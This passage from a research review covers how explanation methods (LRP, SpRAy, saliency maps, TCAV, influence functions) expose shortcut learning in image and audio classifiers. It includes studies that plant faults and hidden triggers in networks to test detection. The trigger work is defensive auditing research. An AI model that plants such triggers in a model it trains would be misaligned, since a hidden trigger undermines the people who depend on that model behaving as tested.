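Removing the tag would lower the score by 6 if unit 1's output is proportional to its input. But if unit 1 outputs nothing until its input exceeds 2, the score would fall by 8, because without the tag the unit's input is only 1. The relevance scores are 6 and 4 in both cases because the rule doesn't use the threshold. LRP divides up the score that the model gave, and finding out what the model would do without the tag requires removing it.

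People choose among several versions of the rule. The basic one becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. One variant adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues had to spread relevance evenly over all the pixels behind each local description, so its heat maps are coarse.

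### Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere

The researchers edited photographs to check what the heat maps suggested. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner where the tag had been disappeared, and the rest of the heat map stayed the same. When they put the tag on a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag made practically no difference to the neural network.

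These edits are much better evidence than the heat maps alone, although they involved only a few pictures. The neural network also serves as a comparison model, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed that having one is important. Here, both the heat maps and the effect of the edit differed between the two models.

A broader comparison of test photographs supported this. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with tags than in those without, while the network did about equally well on both. But comparing groups like this can mislead. Both models did better on horses photographed with the wooden hurdles used in show jumping, though the network's heat maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. The network may have done better because horses at hurdles tend to be facing the camera in mid-jump,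 not because it relied on the hurdles. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs would be a good way to check.

The Fisher vector classifier used another shortcut besides the tag. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them and treated parts of the boats themselves as evidence against a boat. It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

### From one photograph to a group

Somebody has to look at individual heat maps to find shortcuts this way, which is impractical for thousands of photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead. It works as follows:

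1. Compute an LRP heat map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heat map to the ones most similar to it, and use the links to divide the maps into clusters.
4. Estimate how many distinct clusters there are, and pick out classes whose heat maps form clearly separate ones.
5. Have a person look at the clusters and work out what the photographs in each have in common.

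The third and fourth steps use spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a table of the links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal table that records how many links each map has. The method calculates the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heat maps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of 0.1 connects the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.1. The big jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

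SpRAy sorted the heat maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs into four clusters. Heat maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two clusters highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heat maps by position, and the tag's position depends on the shape of the photograph. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by colour and composition and did not reveal the tag.

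A cluster of heat maps supports the claim that the classifier treats many photographs in the same way, whereas a single heat map supports a claim about one photograph. Once a person has worked out that the photographs in a cluster share a tag, they can split all the data into tagged and untagged slices and measure the error rate on each.

But the classifier did well on the tagged horses in this cluster, which SpRAy found without considering whether outputs were correct. The classifier's failures should occur among horses without a tag and other things with one. The dataset had hardly any tagged pictures of other things, so sorting the heat maps would not have produced a cluster of them. The researchers had to infer that such pictures would be a problem and create an example with the sports car. Methods that group a classifier's errors directly, without heat maps, would also have had no such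 errors to group.

### A shortcut that manual inspection had missed

People had already found the copyright tag by looking at heat maps, so finding it again showed only that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. The result for the neural network and aeroplanes was more impressive.

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by copying their edge pixels. For a photograph of an aeroplane, this usually adds a plain strip of blue sky. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane photographs whose heat maps highlighted the top and bottom borders. Earlier manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed this pattern.

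Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by making the photographs square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes. Filling the added space with random noise lowered it most, and filling it with sky blue least. For photographs of other things, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, with more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, so this shortcut was less serious than the tag. But the researchers had introduced it themselves when preparing the images, so inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed it.

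### How well SpRAy recovers known groups

These successes involved shortcuts that were visually simple and fairly common. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained ordinary image networks on five datasets, each with a known shortcut:

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut |
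|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells in an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They used Follicles unchanged. For each of the other datasets, they made two versions, each with 1,000 images for training and validation (choosing between models). In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature and 98% of the other lacked it. The groups that went against the pattern had only eight training images and two validation images each.

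The networks learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network correctly classified 99% of the validation images but only 55.3% of a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label which images had the shortcut feature, and compared its labels with the true ones. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table shows what share of the images SpRAy assigned to each small group belonged there.

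| Dataset | Correct share of the small groups |
|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% |
| Follicles | 76% and 63% |

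Ten pictures showed unsmiling people with a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 pictures in that group, and six of them (20%) belonged there. This could still help a person, who would have found six of the ten by checking all 30. A correction method that relied on SpRAy's labels would have used the wrong label for 24 of the 30 pictures.

The watermark result is surprising, given how easily SpRAy had found the copyright tag. But the tag was either present or absent, whereas every CelebA picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Small groups explain only part of SpRAy's difficulties. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it did well on the group of ten, but only 71% and 65% of its labels were right for the two groups in the other class, which had 250 images each.

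Even these results took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after looking at many plots. They also had to try heat maps from different layers of the network. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could have found the same clusters.

SpRAy sometimes found other patterns instead. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and CelebA Blond images by background colour. These could be additional shortcuts, since both features seem to have been correlated with the classes by chance, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. Such patterns might be useful to someone exploring a new dataset, so the label accuracies may understate SpRAy's usefulness for discovering shortcuts. The accuracies do show that SpRAy is unreliable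 for finding a particular shortcut.

### Correcting a classifier with explanations

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of correcting the networks. Two of them, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, do not use explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO continues to train the whole network, with more weight on the groups where the network does worst.

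P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut feature. P-ClArC, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced, removes differences between images along that direction. If $a$ is an image's activations, $v$ the concept vector with length 1, and $z$ the average activations of images without the feature, it replaces $a$ with

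$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use $v$ to tell images apart. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to changes along $v$.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each image slightly until the network changes its output. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If making the watermark bolder changes the output from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher says the person still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This creates more examples of the cases that were rare.

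The next table shows each corrected network's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups in the test data. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
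| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
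| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The methods that use explanations did better on average, and CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. Some of its advantage probably comes from its teacher, which in these experiments was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. CFKD therefore had knowledge that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender reply that an expert could play this role in practice, which seems reasonable where experts can classify even the rare cases. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses images held back from training. Here it had to reuse images that the networks had usually already learned to classify perfectly, which left little to correct. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

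The averages also hide some failures. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images and could not tell what had gone wrong.

True group labels are rarely available, so the researchers repeated the comparison with SpRAy's labels on the five datasets where those labels were usable. Average accuracy on those five fell from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC, from 71.0% to 70.2% for Group DRO and from 69.6% to 65.7% for DFR. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels reached 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. CFKD, which doesn't use group labels, averaged 85.0%.

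### Choosing a model with two examples

Bad labels weren't the only problem. RR-ClArC's accuracy on symmetric Squares rose from 79.6% with the true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy's slightly less accurate ones. Delzer and Bender think such odd results come mostly from how they had to choose between models.

Each correction method has settings, such as which layer to modify. The researchers tried many combinations and, for every method except CFKD, kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A model that misclassifies 70% of such a group has a 9% chance of classifying both validation images correctly, so among 50 such models we would expect four or five to get both right. Trying more settings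 therefore increases the chance of choosing a model that scored well by luck.

For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the correction came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. For RR-ClArC on symmetric CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 models with the best validation scores would have done about as well on the test data as the best model with true labels, but there was no reason to pick it based on the validation images. Group DRO has fewer settings to try, which may be why its results were steadier.

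Someone who uses an explanation to correctly identify a shortcut, then applies a method that can remove it, might still need more of the rare cases to know whether the method worked.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a network that someone else trained on a huge collection of images without class labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and images it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in these networks. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

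BiLRP, an extension of LRP, explains why a network treats two images as similar. It combines LRP heat maps of both images to show which pairs of regions produced the similarity. Applied to PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, it showed that the similarity between two X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text printed on both. A COVID-19 classifier built on this network had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. On images from the more varied of its two sources, accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. Comparing the two sources would also have revealed the weakness, but unlike BiLRP, that requires knowing where each image came from.

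An experiment with lorries gives stronger evidence because it includes an intervention. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and text from the internet, matched pictures of rubbish lorries by a logo in the corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, matched them by the lorry itself. Kauffmann and colleagues then added the logo to every test picture. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of classifiers built on the other two hardly changed. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%.

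Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of good products. Heat maps showed that it responded partly to fine, pixel-level detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs slightly before comparing them removed the program's reliance on fine detail, and it then performed almost equally well with either method.

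## Tests in which the fault was planted in advance

Lapuschkin and colleagues could check their heat maps of horses because the maps highlighted a copyright tag, which was easy to remove. Most heat maps are harder to check. A map that highlights a bird's head looks sensible but is misleading if the network actually used the sky, and a strange-looking map may correctly describe a strange network. Researchers can get round this by planting a fault in a model or its data, so that they know what a good explanation should reveal. Julius Adebayo and various colleagues ran three such studies, each closer than the last to the situation of an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong.

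### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The crudest planted fault replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't help anyone debug the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a method gives it the same heat maps as a network trained on the correct labels, the method can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

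Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each step backwards through the network, and its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

Two other methods were harder to judge. One multiplies the gradient by the input. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and then multiplies by the difference between the two images. With both, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A row of four pixels, two of which belong to a pen stroke, shows how this can happen:

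| | Background | Stroke | Stroke | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The stroke's scores have different signs in the two networks, but a map that shows only the size of each score will highlight the stroke for both. In the experiments, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost at once when the researchers kept the signs, and stayed much higher when they ignored them.

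Some heat maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a very simple network, which slides one small filter over the image and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In an even area, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. A crisp outline of an object is therefore poor evidence that the network recognised the object.

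Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of image model, finds that the maps change considerably, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures made to contain two objects, with some networks trained to classify them by one object and some by the other. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for a trained one. A photograph of a single bird probably has so little else to highlight that the maps for a good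 network and a useless one look similar.

### Faults in the data, the model and the test images

A network with random weights is easy to detect from its outputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore added faults that are more likely to go unnoticed and tested 15 attribution methods on them in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps revealed |
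|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Almost nothing |
| Lost weights | Randomised layers of a trained network | Guided backpropagation and similar methods missed it |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things | Little that a person could see |

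The network trained with the spurious backgrounds was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had certainly learned the shortcut. The researchers scored the heat maps with the structural similarity index, which compares two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They first compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted all of the background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08. They then used a more lenient ideal, which took into account each method's own map of the empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this ideal, and VarGrad, one of the two lowest scorers in the first comparison, scored highest at 0.98. Even when the fault is planted, a method's score depends on what the researchers decide a correct map would look like.

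The test for wrong labels compared the map for a mislabelled training image with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so someone looking at the map would be unlikely to spot the mistake.

In a user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognising dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each program for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With the three heat-map methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound program, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. But people rejected the mislabelled program mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. For a program that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most people noticed that the maps didn't highlight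 what they expected, but some recommended the program anyway. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on heat maps in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

### Known and unknown signals

These tests favoured the explanations because the researchers always examined images that contained the fault and knew where it was. An engineer who receives a finished model may have no such images and no idea what to look for. A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that situation, and it covered two other kinds of explanation as well as heat maps.

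The study used X-rays of hands, which the models sorted into five stages of physical development, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted three signals, always in images of a single class. Two were easy to see, a hospital tag and a pattern of vertical stripes. The third was a slight blur in the background. To check that a model had really learned to rely on a signal linked to class $j$, they measured

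$$P\bigl(\text{output is } j \text{ after adding the signal} \;\big|\; \text{output was not } j \text{ before}\bigr)$$

They counted a model as faulty if this was above 0.85 for some signal, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then made four comparisons between heat maps, again using structural similarity:

- The *known-signal* score compares a faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
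- The *cause-for-concern* score compares a faulty and a normal model on images without the signal. A high score is bad, because an engineer who had only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The *false-alarm* score compares a faulty and a normal model on images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.
- A variant of the false-alarm score compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the faulty one.

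These are the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image.

| Score | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
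| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heat maps were fairly good at highlighting a tag in the image but poor at revealing the blur, for which the known-signal score never rose above 0.35 in any of the three tasks. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the sanity checks, was best at highlighting the tag but also had the highest false-alarm scores.

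The false alarms are the most worrying result. For the dog photographs, the similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag was:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relied on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Model that ignored the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

An engineer would learn very little from seeing the tag highlighted. With the plain gradient, the map for the model that ignored the tag matched the ideal map better than the map for the model that relied on it. This agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which heat maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network relied on it.

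The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault when the signal is absent. Yet they describe a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and most of the scores are in or near that range, so the maps of faulty and normal models did differ. A useful baseline would be the similarity between the maps of two normal models that start from different random weights. If that were also about 0.37, the difference couldn't be attributed to the fault. In any case, an engineer with only one model has no normal one to compare it with.

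### Concept vectors

Some explanations don't use heat maps at all. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects images that show the concept and others that don't, and feeds them to the network. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer, and its weights form the concept vector $v$. For an image with activations $h$, the sensitivity of the score for class $k$ to the concept is

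$$\nabla_h S_k(h) \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two units, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the class score is (1, 2). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is positive, so moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. They also ran TCAV with only six concepts, the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines to judge bone age, and the scores showed no significant difference between faulty and normal models. A real difference could have gone undetected with so few concepts. Even with more, TCAV can only test for concepts that somebody has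 thought of.

Other methods try to discover concepts automatically, for instance by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of one such method. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Ranking the training examples

Leave-one-out retraining is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Influence functions estimate each example's effect from the trained model instead. For a test image $x_t$ and a training image $x_i$, the influence is

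$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. In a model with one weight, let the gradient be 3 for the test image and 2 for the training image, and let $H$ be 4. The influence is −1.5. Giving the training image slightly more weight would lower the loss on the test image, so the training image is helpful. The user then ranks all the training images by influence and looks at the top ones.

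This worked well in a small trial in the 2020 study. When a test image had the spurious background, 91% of the highest-ranked training images had it too. The researchers also used a related score to find mislabelled images, which made up 10% of the training set, and had to check an average of 11% of the set to find them.

The 2022 study also found that when the test image contained the signal, more of the top training images did too, but this helped only if somebody chose such a test image and noticed what the results had in common. A standard quality check was misleading. It measures how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, assuming that in a good model the most relevant images come from that class. Models that relied on a planted signal scored higher on this check than normal models, presumably because every training image with the signal belonged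 to one class.

Influence functions can also be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

### What people did with the explanations

The 2022 study ended with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated models for recognising dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5 as before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and didn't tell the other. Some people in each group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

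| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model.

Explanations helped a little more than this suggests. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4 ("probably") even after a warning, whereas unwarned people who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3 ("not sure"). The researchers marked these results as statistically significant. Training examples may have just made people more suspicious in general, because the normal model also got a 3. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating from 4 to 3 only for the faulty model. An engineer shouldn't rely on a shift of this size to catch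 a dangerous model, but it might prompt a further test.

### Information that people can't see

People might fail to find a fault because the explanation doesn't contain the information, or because they can't see it there. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and has to decide whether the model being explained relies on a spurious signal. Accuracy clearly above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, means that the explanation carries information about the fault.

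They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks for each signal, on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Data and signal | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
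| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3D shapes, small square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

The heat maps were computed with integrated gradients. For the 3D shapes, faulty networks could be identified from them almost every time, even when the image didn't contain the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use to spot the fault.

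Clark and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores in the 2022 study. When they tested artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise got a known-signal score of 0.965, barely below the 1.000 for perfect maps. Their own measure gave the noise 51% and the perfect maps 82%. Small differences in similarity, such as the one between 0.71 and 0.76 for the dogs, are therefore harder to interpret. The flaw in the scores doesn't explain away the false alarms, however, because their own measure also showed false alarms.

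A trained comparison can extract information that people miss, but it's doubtful how much this helps anyone with an unknown fault. The second classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers could label as faulty or clean only because they had planted the signal. An engineer who could build such a collection would already know what to test for, and could add the signal to some images and see whether the output changed. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise networks that relied on something else. A company might then screen new models without knowing what was wrong with them, and have people examine the suspicious ones.

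### Hidden triggers

A heat map explains a particular image, so it can reveal a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared heat maps with methods that generate new images, like the one behind the dumbbell pictures. They planted 12 triggers in a network trained on ImageNet by altering or relabelling a few of its training images, one in 3,000 for most triggers.

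| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes the output "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the picture makes it "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a test set would have done little to reveal the fault. The researchers began with an easy test of 16 attribution methods, using images that contained the patch and measuring how well each heat map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

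A further test covered methods that need no images with the trigger. People looked at ten generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That is impressive for a fault nobody had shown them, but in practice an engineer doesn't get a list of options that includes the right answer.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One entry beat the 49% record. The organisers had also planted four secret triggers, which are about as close as planted faults can come to unknown ones. Two entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries made concept vectors from words instead of collections of images. It tried a long list of words and picked out those to which the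 faulty network was more sensitive than a clean one. Testing so many concepts gets round TCAV's main limitation, which is that someone has to guess the right concept, but it requires a clean network for comparison and a trigger that has a name. People still found style triggers very hard to identify with any of the methods, as they had with the blur in the 2022 study.

### Coughs in happy speech

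Researchers have since planted faults in data other than images. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough to every "happy" clip in a collection of emotional speech. A classifier trained on the altered clips detected happiness with an AUC of 0.943, up from 0.761 without the coughs.

A variant of LIME explained the classifier's outputs by silencing random stretches of the clip. It replaces LIME's linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between stretches. The stretches the method rated as important matched the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

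Bolaños and colleagues think these explanations would have exposed the problem to someone who didn't know about it. This is plausible, because anyone who plays back the highlighted stretch will hear a cough and know that coughing isn't a sign of happiness. But they didn't test this on listeners, and they measured the match on clips that contained coughs. In the one example they show from a classifier trained on clean clips, the explanation concentrated on the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. They suggest that the cough did affect that classifier slightly, since its training data probably contained few coughs.

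The study also gives a good reason to plant faults or use sounds with known positions. On drum recordings, SHAP ranked best in the usual faithfulness test, which removes the highest-rated parts, but worst when the methods were compared against the true positions of the drum beats.

### Back to the training images

A heat map of the test image may not help when the error comes from a signal missing from the image, like the mark on the invented hospital's X-rays. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) draw the heat map on a training image instead.

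They planted a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. It then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would not have helped anyone find the fault. Their own method first looks for influential training images by comparing gradients:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}})\bigr)$$

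A high value of $S$ means training on one image would also tend to improve the output for the other. The method takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which shows which parts of that image are responsible for its influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the heat maps highlighted the squares.

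In a separate check on small photographs, Bacha and George kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that their method rated highest, then trained the network for one more step on the resulting image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The heat maps therefore contain some information about what the network learns from an image.

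This seems a useful addition, because it starts from an error and leads to something a developer can change. Its evidence on shortcuts is still limited, because a red square is very easy to notice and the researchers knew it was there. They did vary how many training images had the square, and found that the maps gave it more importance as the network relied on it more, which is some protection against false alarms.

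### Stages of training

Developers often train a model in several stages with different data, and may want to know which stage introduced a fault. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's performance and the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model, so they estimate it from a record of the original training.

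The idea is easiest to see with a single weight and the simplest training procedure. Suppose that one step changes the weight by $w$. Each later step with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $H$ turns that change into approximately

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta H)\,w$$

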